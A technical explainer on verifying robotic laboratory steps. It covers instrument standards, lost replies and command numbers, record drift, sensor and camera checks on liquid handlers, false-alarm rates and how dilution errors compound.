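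"Finished successfully" means the driver's code ran to its end without raising an error. What else it means depends on the programmer. *Adding an observable command*, a tutorial from UniteLabs, which builds SiLA 2 drivers, shows a command that opens the door of a simulated thermocycler, a machine that heats and cools samples. The command's final response includes a true-or-false value named "Door open". On a real machine, a driver could read that value from a switch on the door frame or set it to true once the motor stops, and the orchestrator would receive the same value either way.

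Error messages can be more informative than success messages. UniteLabs' *Error handling in connectors* describes four classes of error, which differ in what they imply about a dispense. It further divides execution errors by whether the driver's author declared them in advance.

| SiLA 2 error | Example | Has liquid moved? |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | The volume is out of range | No, because the check comes before execution |
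| Framework | A second command arrives while the first is running | Not because of the second command, but the first may still be dispensing |
| Execution, declared | No labware at the expected position | Possibly, and the error's identifier may narrow it down |
| Execution, undeclared | An unexpected hardware fault | Possibly, with only a text message to go on |
| Communication | The network connection drops | Unknown |

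UniteLabs advises that the driver must avoid side effects from partial execution if a connection fails in the middle of a command. Good code can do this for a setting by keeping the old value until the new one is complete, but it can't take back 30 microlitres already dispensed into a well.

*LAP* (2026), which proposes a protocol between agents and instruments, calls SiLA 2 the most mature open standard for connecting instruments, but notes that it has no provisions for AI clients. Like its predecessors, SiLA 2 assumes that a fixed program will send commands its programmer chose in advance. That programmer could find out what "finished successfully" means on each machine, but an agent that learns about a new device through its command list has only the written description to rely on.

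### LADS: states of the device

The Laboratory and Analytical Device Standard (LADS) builds on OPC UA, a general standard for industrial communication. The central idea of LADS is a state machine, a fixed set of states with permitted moves between them. According to the OPC Foundation's *FunctionalStateMachineType ObjectType Definition*, a unit starts in Stopped, goes to Running when a program begins, and passes through Stopping before returning to Stopped. A fault or an abort command sends it through Aborting to Aborted, where it stays until someone corrects the fault and sends a Clear command.

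Suppose the liquid handler offers the whole dilution as a LADS program. The exchange below follows the *FunctionalUnitStateMachineType Definition* and the OPC Foundation's overview, *General information on LADS and OPC UA*.

| Message or reading | What the orchestrator can conclude |
|---|---|
| The orchestrator calls StartProgram with the dilution program, its own job and task identifiers, and a list of samples | Nothing yet |
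| The handler returns a run identifier | It has accepted the request and created a run |
| The state changes from Stopped to Running | The run has started |
| The handler updates the current step and the elapsed time | The program has reached that step |
| The program reaches its completion state, and its results are complete | The handler has finished the program |
| The state returns to Stopped | The handler can take another program |

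None of these messages shows that each well contains the right liquid. A liquid handler with pressure sensors could include their readings in the results, but a program can also complete without any readings. The list of samples doesn't show what is in the wells either, because it comes from the orchestrator, so if the wrong plate is on the deck, the results will still list the right one.

The Stopped state alone also doesn't prove that a program finished normally. A unit is in that state before its first program, after a normal finish and after a Stop command, and the standard also allows it after an error halts the unit. An orchestrator therefore has to check the completion state and the results as well.

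### When the reply never arrives

Suppose that after the dilution, the orchestrator sends the handler a command to add 50 microlitres of enzyme solution to A2, which holds 100 microlitres of compound at 50 micromolar. The connection drops before any reply arrives. The command may never have reached the handler, or the handler may have dispensed the enzyme and only its reply was lost.

If the first command worked and the orchestrator repeats it, A2 gets 100 microlitres of enzyme solution. This makes the enzyme 1.5 times as concentrated as intended and dilutes the compound to 25 micromolar instead of 33. If the first command failed and the orchestrator moves on, A2 gets no enzyme and stays colourless, so it looks exactly like a well in which the compound has blocked the enzyme completely.

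No retry rule can solve this alone. The orchestrator receives no reply in both cases, so any rule based only on the missing reply must act the same way in both and will be wrong in one. Documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes two options for software, neither of which guarantees that a step runs exactly once. Under "at least once", an interrupted step runs again, so the well could get 50 or 100 microlitres. Under "at most once", the system records that a step is starting before it runs, and marks an interrupted step as interrupted instead of repeating it, so the well could get nothing or 50 microlitres.

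Orchestrators usually notice the problem through a timeout, a limit on how long they wait for an answer. A five-second limit on a ten-second dispense would raise an alarm every time, while a one-hour limit could leave a plate standing with the reaction under way. The remaining time that SiLA 2 devices report, or the estimated run time in LADS, is a better basis for the limit than a fixed number. But a network timeout means only that the result is unknown, according to *OpenAgenet* (2026), a specification for networks of software agents. The specification recommends using the original request's identifier to ask about it before repeating any request that changes something.

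A heartbeat is a short message that a device or its control computer sends at regular intervals. If the heartbeats stop, the orchestrator can detect the break in communication sooner than it would with a long timeout. It still can't tell what the device is doing, because a liquid handler that has lost its network connection may keep dispensing. Continued heartbeats prove little more, since the program that sends them can run normally while the pipette is stuck.

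### Command numbers

A unique command number can make a repeated command harmless. The orchestrator gives the dispense command a number, say 4711, and saves it before sending the command. The device keeps a list of the numbers it has handled, with the results. If the reply is lost and 4711 arrives again, the device returns the saved result without dispensing again. *Nexus* (2026) describes a system that handles agents' commands on computers and phones this way. If the original request is still running, the system combines the repeat with it. Its list has a limited size, so the entry could be gone by the time a late repeat arrives.

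Both the sender and the device have to support the scheme. In SiLA 2, the device issues the identifier with its confirmation, so an orchestrator that never receives the confirmation has no identifier to ask about. In LADS, StartProgram carries the orchestrator's own task identifier, so the orchestrator could reconnect and look for that identifier among the device's results. However, the method's definition does not require a device to ignore a second call with the same identifier. The state machine does not allow a repeat during the run, because a program starts only from Stopped, but a repeat after the run has ended could start the whole dilution again.

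Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested such protections in software. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Xu sent a test database requests that language models had written earlier, and dropped or delayed the replies after the database had made the change. Three simpler set-ups each repeated the change in 66 of 100 trials. The full set-up never repeated it, using command numbers together with a saved log of actions and a check of the database after a failure.

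All the repeats came from requests to add an alert or write a support ticket. Requests to change the status of a case never took effect twice, because the database made the change only if the case still had its old status. Dispensing is like adding an alert, because repeating the command can add another 50 microlitres to the well. Moving a plate between slots is closer to changing a status, but only if something checks the slots before the arm moves. UniteLabs' *Error recovery* warns that repeating a completed plate move will cause a crash.

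Xu then switched off the database check and kept the command numbers. The system still made no duplicate changes, but it could not determine the outcome in any of the 100 trials on Linux or the 99 on Windows. With the check on, it determined every outcome. Command numbers prevent a second action but don't show whether the first one happened. That cause is clear enough, even though the trials reused a small set of requests and so don't amount to hundreds of independent cases.

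The full set-up ran at about three actions per second on the Windows machine, roughly a seventh of the simplest version's speed. That is slow for software but would hardly matter for a liquid handler, which needs seconds for each transfer. Xu's results are harder to apply to a laboratory because the system can look up what happened in the database's record of every change, and a well of enzyme solution has no such record.

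### A crash in the middle of a dispense

Suppose the handler loses power when 30 of the 50 microlitres have left the tip. After it restarts, the orchestrator sends command 4711 again. If the handler writes each number to its list before dispensing, it finds 4711 there with no result. The entry shows only that the command started, so the well could contain anything from 0 to 50 microlitres. If the handler writes the number only after dispensing, it doesn't find 4711, treats the command as new and adds another 50 microlitres, for a total of 80.

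A database avoids this gap by saving the change and the command number together, so either both survive a crash or neither does. A pipette can't do that, because pushing liquid out of a tip and writing to a disk are separate events, and the power can always fail between them.

The orchestrator can read back the device's state after the restart. The plunger position might show that the plunger had covered 60% of its stroke, provided the handler kept the position and didn't return the plunger to its starting point on power-up. But this reading only shows how far the motor moved, and it would be the same if the tip were blocked. Readings that are combined must also describe the same physical state. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) warns that pairing an old camera image with a newer camera position mixes two physical states. Its software therefore stores the image, the calibration and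 the robot's state as one snapshot. Pairing a plunger position from before the crash with a photograph from after the restart could mislead in the same way.

If no reading can show whether a step was completed, the safest course is to stop. UniteLabs advises retrying automatically only when an operation is idempotent, and pausing for a person when in doubt. The software that Möller and colleagues wrote for their robot compares its saved state with what is running whenever it starts up. If the process died during a campaign, the software puts the robot into an error state instead of resuming. It recovers from some faults automatically, since most unexpected faults are brief and disappear when it rebuilds its connections, but it calls for a person when the same fault occurs twice in a row.

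### How the record drifts

An orchestrator can update its record when it sends a command, when the device reports completion, or when a check has verified the effect. If it updates when it sends the command, the record will show 50 microlitres of enzyme as added even if the command never arrived. If it waits for the completion message, the record will omit enzyme that the liquid handler dispensed before the connection dropped, and will include transfers in which the tip drew air instead of liquid.

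Small differences in volume also add up. Suppose a trough starts with 5,000 microlitres of enzyme solution, and the handler dispenses 50 into each of 96 wells. The record shows 200 microlitres left. If each draw removes 52 microlitres because a little liquid clings to the tip, only 8 remain, and the last few tips may have drawn air.

A correct record can also become false later if someone moves a plate or liquid evaporates. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats such a change differently from an outcome that was never certain. In its example, a robot must open a cabinet, put an object inside and close it. If the system confirmed that the cabinet was open and the door later swung shut, opening it again is a necessary repair. If the robot may already have put the object inside, the system has to look for evidence or stop. It may try again only if a check shows that the object isn't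 there and the rules for that action allow a retry. In a laboratory, the same distinction could apply to a plate reader's drawer that has closed and an enzyme that may already have been added. The system completed all 14 test conditions that it was supposed to complete and issued no forbidden commands, but only in simulation.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends a record that lets a reader follow one sample through every step and see whether each command was acknowledged, physically verified or left unresolved. The "unresolved" label is useful because a record with only "done" and "not done" forces the orchestrator to choose one for A2 without enough evidence. If A2 is marked unresolved, a precondition can block the next step that depends on it, and the analysis can leave A2's reading out of the curve.

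### UniLabOS and verified transfers

*UniLabOS* (2025) describes an open-source operating system for laboratories that is designed to prevent drift by how it updates its record. Databases usually offer four operations: create, read, update and delete. UniLabOS adds a fifth, transfer, making the set CRUTD. (Safe-SDL, a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, uses the same letters in a different sense.) Create registers a new item, such as a bottle of reagent. Read looks up or measures a state without changing where anything is. Update changes a property, such as a temperature setting. Delete moves an item to an archive so that no later step can use it.

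In UniLabOS, a transfer is any movement of material, from pipetting between wells to carrying a vial between stations. UniLabOS first checks that a path exists, that the constraints hold and that nothing else has reserved the items. It then runs the transfer and updates the record only after the devices confirm the action and a further check confirms the result. If that check fails, UniLabOS restores the old record and reports an error.

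Restoring the volume record after an interrupted transfer doesn't put the liquid back. Suppose wells A1 and A2 start with 200 and 100 microlitres, and the liquid handler draws 100 from A1, dispenses 60 into A2 and stops. A1 now holds 100 microlitres, A2 holds 160, and 40 are still in the tip. The restored record lists 200 and 100, so it is wrong for both wells. Marking both volumes as unresolved would be more accurate.

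The UniLabOS team ran the system in four settings, including a liquid-handling workstation and a synthesis station that made 5.3 grams of a product whose purity they confirmed by NMR. In the most relevant test, at a battery-electrolyte laboratory with three workstations, the team disconnected the computer that controlled cell assembly. The scheduler detected the missing heartbeat and paused the tasks that depended on that computer, while the station that mixed electrolytes kept working. After the connection returned, the two sides reconciled their records.

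That test shows that UniLabOS can contain a network failure and reconcile two databases, but not that either database matched what was on the bench. UniLabOS lets a local computer continue with queued tasks during an outage, so machines may have moved material. The central record then depends on what the local one contains.

The paper says CRUTD keeps the digital record and physical reality in "strict synchronization", but it doesn't report how often the two differed. None of the case studies describes a failed transfer that the final check caught. The paper leaves automatic recovery from physical faults to future work.

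The definition of Transfer requires confirmation by a sensor or camera "where available". On a liquid handler with neither, the only evidence of a transfer is the handler's own report that its motion has finished. If the tip draws air from A1 instead of liquid, UniLabOS would still add 100 microlitres to its record for A2.

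## How can sensors show that a step really happened?

A pressure sensor behind the pipette tip would have detected that empty transfer, because air enters a tip more easily than liquid does. This is an example of sensor confirmation, which uses a measurement, rather than the command itself, as evidence that a step had its intended physical effect.

Sensors give only indirect evidence that a step happened. On a liquid handler, they measure pressure, capacitance, weight, light or temperature, and software infers from those readings whether, for example, 100 microlitres of compound arrived in well A2. Each kind of inference can miss different failures.

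### Pressure inside the pipette

Many robotic pipettes have a cushion of air between the plunger and the liquid. When the plunger rises, the air expands and its pressure drops, so the higher pressure of the room pushes liquid up into the tip. After the plunger stops, the pressure in the cushion stays slightly below the room's because the difference holds up the liquid. For a column of water 20 millimetres high, the difference is about 200 pascals, or 0.2% of atmospheric pressure, so the sensor measuring it has to be sensitive.

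| What happens | Pressure while the plunger rises | Pressure after it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Normal draw | Drops, then levels off as liquid flows in | Slightly below atmospheric |
| A clot blocks the tip | Keeps falling | Far below atmospheric, recovering slowly if at all |
| The liquid runs out and air follows | Drops, then jumps back towards atmospheric | Closer to atmospheric than normal |
| The well is empty | Hardly changes | Atmospheric |

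Hamilton's monitoring software records a pressure curve for every pipetting channel and, according to Setty and colleagues, compares it with an expected band for that type of liquid. Each type needs its own band because a thick liquid flows slowly and lowers the pressure much as a partial clot does. If someone enters the wrong liquid type, the software can flag a good draw or miss a partly blocked one.

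The curve doesn't show liquid on the outside of the tip, which spoiled the inducer doses in Darmstadt. It would also look normal if the tip drew a full 100 microlitres from a layer of settled dye.

### Finding the surface

A pipette tip has to go deep enough to avoid drawing air, but not so deep that liquid clings to its outside. Capacitive level detection uses conductive plastic tips. The tip and the deck act as the plates of a capacitor, and the capacitance jumps when the tip touches a conductive liquid. Pressure-based detection moves a little air through the tip as it descends, and the pressure changes abruptly when liquid closes the opening. This also works with liquids that conduct poorly, such as oils. Setty and colleagues note that Tecan combines both methods.

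Measuring the liquid level before and after a transfer can confirm the volume transferred. In a flat-bottomed well with a cross-section of 32 square millimetres, 100 microlitres stands about 3.1 millimetres high, and adding another 100 microlitres raises the level to about 6.3 millimetres. If the tip delivered only air to well A2, the level would stay at 3.1 millimetres.

Foam can trigger both methods, because foam on a conductive buffer also conducts and a film of it can close the tip's opening. The handler then registers the top of the foam as the liquid surface and draws air. Even 0.3 millimetres of foam would add about 10 microlitres to the calculated volume. Neither method can distinguish plain buffer from buffer with dissolved compound, because the liquid level is the same.

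### Weighing

Weighing is the most direct way to measure a volume. A hundred microlitres of water weighs 100 milligrams, and a good laboratory balance can easily detect a 10% error. Converting weight to volume requires the liquid's density. The common solvent DMSO is about 10% denser than water, so software that assumes the liquid is water would overestimate the volume of DMSO by about 10%.

Weighing the plate would not confirm the dilution. Each transfer moves liquid between wells on the same plate, so the total weight stays the same whether the transfer works or not. A balance can confirm that enzyme was added to the plate, but not which well received it.

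Laboratories therefore often test a pipette beforehand by weighing the liquid it dispenses. *RoboCulture* (2025), which describes a robot for growing cells, compared the robot's pipetting with that of four experienced people, who each made five transfers at every volume. The robot was at least as accurate. This result supports using the robot's pipette but doesn't confirm any particular transfer in a later experiment.

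A camera can sometimes replace the balance. *A feedback-driven brain organoid platform enables automated maintenance* describes a system that feeds small clumps of laboratory-grown brain tissue. Crystals and debris can block its tubing while it removes old medium. A camera photographs the collecting vessel in front of a light panel, and software estimates the volume. If too little has arrived, the system takes corrective action until the volume is right or it sends a request for help. This check doesn't show whether the tissue received fresh medium.

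### Tips, plates and labels

A simple sensor, such as a switch or a light beam, can detect whether a plate or other object is in its slot, but not whether it is the right one. A barcode can identify a plate if the label was put on the right plate, but it doesn't show what the wells contain.

*Principles of computer-controlled linear motion applied to an open-source affordable liquid handler* describes OTTO, a low-cost machine that prepares genetic tests. Fewer than 1% of its pipette tips were malformed, with off-centre ends that could miss the well. At 1%, a rack of 96 contains about one such tip. The builders added two optical sensors at right angles to measure how far each tip was off-centre. These sensors wouldn't detect a clog inside a straight tip.

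Cameras can check several of these things at once. In *Automated pipette failure monitoring using image processing for point-of-care testing devices*, Park, Yeon and colleagues (2018) used an inexpensive smartphone camera to look for badly inserted tips and pump faults. Tecan's DeckCheck photographs the whole deck after loading and compares it with a stored picture. In *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers*, Qiu, Kamrany and colleagues (2026) report that DeckCheck's manual lists differences it can't flag, including the wrong type of tip, some missing tubes and a plate rotated by 180 degrees. The rotated plate was one of the six faults in the Carnegie Mellon pilot.

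Qiu and colleagues built a checker that identifies each object instead of comparing pictures. A webcam outside an Opentrons liquid handler photographs the deck. Software divides the picture into slots, identifies the labware in each and compares the result with the protocol, all within about two to four seconds. On a correctly loaded deck, 331 of 348 identifications (95.1%) were right. Fifteen of the 17 errors involved one aluminium block that closely resembles another.

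In a second test, with three camera positions and two kinds of lighting, 97.7% of the results were right. The errors were concentrated in a few conditions. From one position, the software misidentified the same block in all 25 pictures under one kind of lighting but identified it correctly in all 25 under the other. Taking more pictures under the same conditions and using the majority result would not have corrected this error.

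Both tests used correctly loaded decks, so they measured false alarms, not how often the checker catches a real mistake. The checker also can't measure volumes or detect a single missing tip, and it doesn't stop the robot. That is acceptable while a person is loading the deck and can respond, but not overnight.

### LIRA: checking what the robot has just put down

Labware can also end up in the wrong place during a run. LIRA, a camera module developed at the University of Liverpool, checks a robot's placements right after the robot makes them. Zhou, Veeramani and colleagues tested it with a mobile robot that carries racks and plates between instruments (*Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories*, 2025).

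At each station, the robot's camera finds a printed marker, and software uses it to correct the arm's position. The robot sets down a rack, moves the camera to a fixed viewpoint and takes a picture. A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, then answers a standard question, such as whether the white eight-hole rack is properly in its holder. If the answer is no, the model also gives the direction of the error and whether the robot can correct it. If the rack is only shifted, the robot pushes it slightly and checks again, repeating until the answer is yes. If the rack is rotated, the workflow pauses for a person.

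The team fine-tuned the model on 540 pictures of racks and plates, some correctly placed and others deliberately offset. This raised its accuracy on test cases from 42.9% to 97.9%. A conventional image classifier trained on the same pictures reached 86.3%. In 200 further tests, people moved racks and plates by hand, and LIRA made five errors (97.5% correct). Two involved plates for an X-ray instrument and three involved a rack for an NMR spectrometer. Zhou and colleagues attribute the NMR errors mainly to a cluttered background and also report trouble with a rack that was the same colour as its holder.

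LIRA made the workflow faster. Finding a marker took 5 seconds, while the older method, touching a reference cube, took about 53. Total arm time fell from 1,367 to 873 seconds, even with 11 added inspections. The average position error was 1.5 millimetres with small markers and 1.0 with large ones, close to the touch method's 0.9. In an eight-hour endurance test, the robot completed all 600 pickups and insertions.

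No placement errors occurred on their own during testing, so people had staged every error that LIRA caught. The five wrong answers are not broken down into missed errors and false alarms. If each inspection had an independent 2.5% chance of giving a wrong answer, about a quarter of runs with 11 inspections would include at least one. A false alarm could do harm because the robot might push a well-placed rack out of position. LIRA checks only the rack's position, so a rack holding the wrong vials would pass.

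### Cameras on the pipette tip

Setty and colleagues used a webcam to monitor the Opentrons OT-2, which has no pressure sensor. For each well, their system, AEGIS, takes four pictures of the tip as it draws liquid, moves, dispenses and lifts away. Each picture is 48 by 48 pixels, so one transfer becomes a list of 9,216 brightness values. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, finds 15 patterns that together describe nearly all the variation among normal transfers. The software then rebuilds each new transfer's brightness values from those patterns alone. The anomaly score is the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt values, and a high score suggests that something unusual happened.

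The team tested the model on plates that were not in its training data. It caught 23 of 36 staged failures, a recall of 64%. Of its 29 alarms, 23 were real, a precision of 79%. It caught all three transfers in which three quarters of the liquid stayed in the tip, but only one of the three in which a quarter stayed. It caught only one of six air bubbles.

In live use, a vision-language model examines the suspicious wells and decides whether to pause the robot. With red or yellow dye, the two stages together caught an incomplete dispense in three of five runs per colour. When the vision-language model examined every well, it caught all five. With water, the two stages caught none of five and examining every well caught one, because clear liquid in a clear tip is almost invisible from the side. The compound in the running example would probably be just as hard to photograph.

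The robot stopped about 13 seconds after a failed dispense. If a protocol uses one tip for several wells, that can be too late to protect the next well.

A better camera set-up can make bubbles much easier to detect. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs*, had a liquid handler at Northwestern University hold each tip still in front of a fixed industrial camera and a black background. The team collected 3,202 usable pictures and kept 480 for the final test, including 255 that showed bubbles. The system missed one bubble and raised one false alarm, giving precision and recall of 99.6%. The check takes less than three seconds per draw, or under half a minute for the eight transfers of the dilution.

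The gap between detecting 254 of 255 bubbles and detecting one of six is partly due to differences between the tests. Some of the bubbles that Setty and colleagues staged may have been too small for a webcam to show. The Northwestern team discarded blurred and badly framed pictures and tested its detector on pictures from the same set-up as the training pictures, so the detector may do worse on another robot. The Northwestern system also photographs the tip before dispensing, so it can't show what reached the well.

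### Signals from the final instrument

A fault can also leave traces in the final measurement. High-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC) pumps a sample through a packed column and records a peak as each component comes out. An air bubble can shift, distort or erase a peak. It also disturbs the pump pressure, which the instrument already records.

Gusev, Kline and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning anomaly detection of automated HPLC experiments in the cloud laboratory*, trained a neural network to recognise the disturbance that bubbles cause. They used data from Emerald Cloud Lab, which runs experiments for remote customers. They started with about 25,000 past runs, 93 of which an expert had marked as affected by bubbles. Models then selected likely and doubtful cases for the expert to label, which raised the number of runs marked as affected to 700.

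The team tested the final network on 967 new runs, all of which an expert also labelled. It found 237 of the 256 affected runs and raised 20 false alarms, for a recall of 93% and a precision of 92%. According to the supplementary tables from Gusev and colleagues, 13 of the 19 missed runs came from one combination of separation method and detector, where the network found only 14 of 27 affected runs. The network's training data contained no confirmed bubble from that combination.

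The network also helped find a faulty instrument. One of eight HPLC systems had unusually high bubble scores, which the laboratory traced to malfunctioning pump valves. The scores fell after the repair. Emerald already tested its instruments with known samples every week or month, but these tests appeared less sensitive to such faults. More than 90% of the time, bubbles did not appreciably change what the tests measured. A correct bubble alarm is therefore a reason to examine a result, but not always to discard it.

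Pressure in the HPLC system can't reveal an earlier mistake. If the liquid handler put the wrong compound in the vial, the pressure would look normal.

### Letting a reading control the step

The checks described so far happen after at least part of an action, which can be too late if the action is dangerous. In sensor-gated execution, a step continues only while a sensor reading stays within a set range.

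Leroy Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow used this method to add hydrogen peroxide to a thioether, a type of sulphur compound. The reaction releases a lot of heat, and the published procedure sets a limit of 75 °C. Leonov, Hammer and colleagues (2024) describe the set-up in *An integrated self-optimizing programmable chemical synthesis and reaction engine*. A probe in the flask measures the temperature as the robot slowly adds peroxide. If the temperature passes a threshold, the software delays the next addition. The robot made a 25-gram batch this way without exceeding the limit during the addition.

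The gate covered only the addition. When the robot then heated the mixture to 85 °C, as the published procedure required, the reaction released heat uncontrollably. The probe recorded the rise, but no rule used the reading to control the heater. Unreacted peroxide is one possible explanation for the runaway. A low temperature during the addition can mean the reaction is under control, or that it is slow and peroxide is building up. A probe can also miss a hot spot in a poorly stirred flask.

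The platform's other sensors give cruder evidence. One detects only whether a tube contains liquid, so it can reveal a missing reagent but not a volume that is slightly too low. A colour sensor shows when a reaction has used up its iodine, so the robot can end the step then. Leonov and colleagues used the rate of colour change instead of fixed colour thresholds, which proved unreliable because the light in the room changed.

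### How many alarms are real?

A gate or camera that stops the robot too often can waste a night of robot time. As an illustration, suppose a run has 200 steps, each with a 0.5% chance of failing, and a sensor detects 95% of failures but raises a false alarm on 1% of successful steps. On average, one step fails and 199 succeed, so the sensor raises 0.95 true alarms and 1.99 false ones per run. About a third of its alarms are real, and about 86% of runs have at least one false alarm.

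A second sensor with the same error rates changes these numbers, but the effect depends on whether its errors are independent of the first sensor's.

| Rule for stopping | True alarms per run | False alarms per run | Share of alarms that are real | Failures missed per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor raises an alarm | 0.95 | 1.99 | 32% | 0.05 |
| Both must agree, errors independent | 0.90 | 0.02 | 98% | 0.10 |
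| Either is enough, errors independent | 1.00 | 3.96 | 20% | 0.003 |
| Both must agree, half of each sensor's false alarms shared | 0.90 | 1.00 | 47% | 0.10 |
| Both must agree, all errors shared | 0.95 | 1.99 | 32% | 0.05 |

Requiring two sensors to agree before raising an alarm removes nearly all false alarms if their errors are independent, but it doubles the number of missed failures. That may be a good trade when only an inexpensive plate is at risk. For a step that could injure someone, stopping when either sensor raises an alarm makes more sense.

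The second check can also run only when the first one flags a possible problem. AEGIS, for example, sends only about 16% of wells to its vision-language model. Setty and colleagues estimate that this costs $1.63 per 96-well plate, compared with $10.33 for examining every well.

A second sensor may add nothing if the same problem causes errors in both. Two cameras under the same lamp can both give wrong readings because of the same reflection, and foam can cause false readings in both kinds of level detector. The two stages of AEGIS use different models but the same pictures, so neither was reliable with water. Combining the camera with a pressure sensor would be better, because drawing clear liquid still changes the pressure.

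Published scores can make detectors look better than they would be in routine use, because real failures are rare and researchers stage them for tests. In *Detecting anomalies from liquid transfer videos in automated laboratory setting*, for example, most of the videos show abnormal events. The last column below estimates how many alarms would be real if only 0.5% of cases were faulty and the recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same as in the tests.

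| Detector | Faulty cases in the test | Precision in the test | Good cases that raised an alarm | Real alarms at a 0.5% fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble camera, Liu and colleagues | 255 of 480 | 99.6% | 1 of 225 | About 53% |
| HPLC network, Gusev and colleagues | 256 of 967 | 92% | 20 of 711 | About 14% |
| AEGIS first stage, Setty and colleagues | 36 of 46 | 79% | 6 of 10 | About 0.5% |

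These are rough estimates, especially for the bubble camera, which made one false alarm, and for AEGIS, whose test had only ten good cases. Without its second stage, AEGIS would be unusable at that fault rate. The HPLC test didn't rely on staged faults, but bubbles affected 26% of its new runs, and the team had expected about 1%. At the expected rate, only about a quarter of the network's alarms would have been real.

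### When the sensor is wrong

The error rates above hold only if the sensors stay as accurate as they were in testing. But sensors can drift, freeze or lose their calibration, even if nobody falsifies their readings.

On the same hardware, AEGIS gave normal wells an average score of about 0.014 on one day and 0.028 on another, probably because the lighting and camera settings changed. A threshold set on the first day could have flagged normal transfers on the second, so the system sets a new normal range at the start of each run, using the first six wells. It uses medians, so one bad well has little effect. But if several of the six are bad, perhaps because of a badly seated tip rack, the fault becomes part of the normal range.

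A frozen sensor keeps reporting the same value. In the peroxide reaction, a reading stuck at 60 °C would let the addition continue while the flask overheated. Checking the timestamp of each reading helps if the sensor has stopped sending, but not if it keeps sending the old value with a new timestamp. Most real readings fluctuate slightly, so a value that stays identical to the last digit for several minutes is suspicious.

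Software can also test a sensor by causing a change that the sensor should detect. A 50-watt heater should warm 500 grams of water by about 7 °C in five minutes if little heat escapes. If the reading hasn't changed, either the heater or the probe has failed, and the step should stop.

Miscalibration is harder to notice because the sensor still responds to changes. Repeating the measurement gives the same wrong value, so the laboratory needs to measure a sample whose value it already knows. In the running example, a person could prepare dye at several known concentrations and put it in spare wells. If the plate reader gives wrong values for these wells too, the reader is the likely cause. If it reads them correctly but the values for the dilution row are wrong, the transfers are more likely to be the cause.

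The known samples must not share the fault under investigation. If the liquid handler prepares them from the same stock as the experiment, a wrong stock concentration affects both. *Construction of a Calibration Curve for Lycopene on a Liquid-Handling Platform* describes plates with a planned pattern of dilutions, repeated rows and blank wells. The team used regression on each plate's readings to find transfer errors. Repeated rows can expose an isolated bad transfer, but the team warns that some faults, such as a changing volume in a shared reservoir, can affect many wells together. If the reader drifts at 3 a.m., a control at the start of the night can't reveal it, but a second control at the end can.

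The laboratory can also compare a reading with a prediction. If it adds a harmless dye to the compound stock, each twofold dilution should halve the dye's blank-subtracted absorbance. If A1 reads 0.80, A2 should read 0.40. If the tip carried only air, A2 would read close to zero, revealing the missing transfer despite the handler's "done" message.

Software can also learn from earlier measurements what to expect. *Autonomous Electrochemistry Platform with Real-Time Normality Testing of Voltammetry Measurements Using ML* (2025) applies this to voltammetry, which measures how the current through a sample changes with voltage. Its classifiers correctly separated normal from abnormal measurements under four conditions.

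When a sensor reading doesn't match the prediction, the mismatch alone isn't enough to tell whether the sensor, the step or the prediction is wrong. A new compound may produce a curve unlike any in the training data because its chemistry is new, so it is safer to run a known sample on the same instrument before rejecting the result.

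## How does an early error change later measurements?

A transfer that delivers 90 microlitres instead of 100 can easily go unnoticed, because the liquid in the receiving well stands only about 0.3 millimetres lower than it should and the liquid handler reports success. The damage depends mostly on whether the shortfall happens once or at every step.

### From one well to the next

Let *c* be the concentration in one well, *v* the volume that the handler moves out of it, and *D* the volume of buffer already in the next well. The next well's concentration is *c* times the transfer ratio *r* = *v*/(*v* + *D*). In the running example *v* and *D* are both 100 microlitres, so *r* is 0.5. Each further step multiplies by another ratio, and in logarithms the multiplications become a sum:

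ln *c*ₖ = ln *c*₀ + ln *r*₁ + ln *r*₂ + … + ln *r*ₖ

An error at one step changes one term, and the sum for every later well includes that term. If the first transfer delivers only 90 microlitres, *r*₁ is 90/190, or 0.474, and A2 and all the wells after it are about 5% too dilute. This is less than the 10% shortfall in transferred volume because the missing liquid also makes the total volume smaller. For small errors, the percentage error in concentration is (1 − *r*) times the percentage error in *v*. The factor (1 − *r*) is one half for a twofold dilution and nine tenths for a tenfold one.

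If all eight transfers deliver 90 microlitres, the errors multiply, and the last well has 0.947^8, or about 65%, of its intended concentration.

Independent random errors partly cancel, so the combined error grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If the transferred volume varies with a standard deviation of 2%, each step adds about 1%, and eight steps add 1% × √8, or 2.8%. If the buffer volumes also vary by 2%, the total is 4%.

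| Error in the transfers | After 1 step | After 4 | After 8 | After 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First transfer 10% short, the rest correct | 5% low | 5% low | 5% low | 5% low |
| Every transfer 10% short | 5% low | 19% low | 35% low | 58% low |
| Every transfer 2% short | 1% low | 4% low | 8% low | 15% low |
| Random variation of 2% | ±1% | ±2% | ±2.8% | ±4% |

After eight steps, a steady 2% shortfall causes nearly three times as much error as a random variation of the same size. A pipette can therefore be very repeatable and still make the end of a long series inaccurate. *PANDA* (2024), which describes a self-driving laboratory for polymer films, compares two pipetting techniques. One delivered 94.8 microlitres on average with a standard deviation of 1.7, and the other 70.6 with a standard deviation of 4.0. The team chose the first for its smaller scatter and then calibrated it, since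 software can correct a constant shortfall. In the running example, a handler that delivered 94.8 microlitres for every 100 would leave the last well 19% too dilute, while the scatter would add only about 2.6%.

Errors can be much larger when equipment hasn't been calibrated. *Scalable Low-Cost Laboratory Automation* (2026) describes a robot that works the plunger of an ordinary pipette. An early timing setting made it dispense 8 to 59% too much liquid, until the team recalibrated it by weighing the liquid.

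Even a dilution factor close to the intended 2 can lead to a sizeable error after many steps. After Delley and colleagues raised the pipette tips in their dye experiment, the average factors were between 1.92 and 1.99. A factor of 1.92 at all 11 steps would make the last well 57% too concentrated, while a factor of 1.99 would make it 6% too concentrated.

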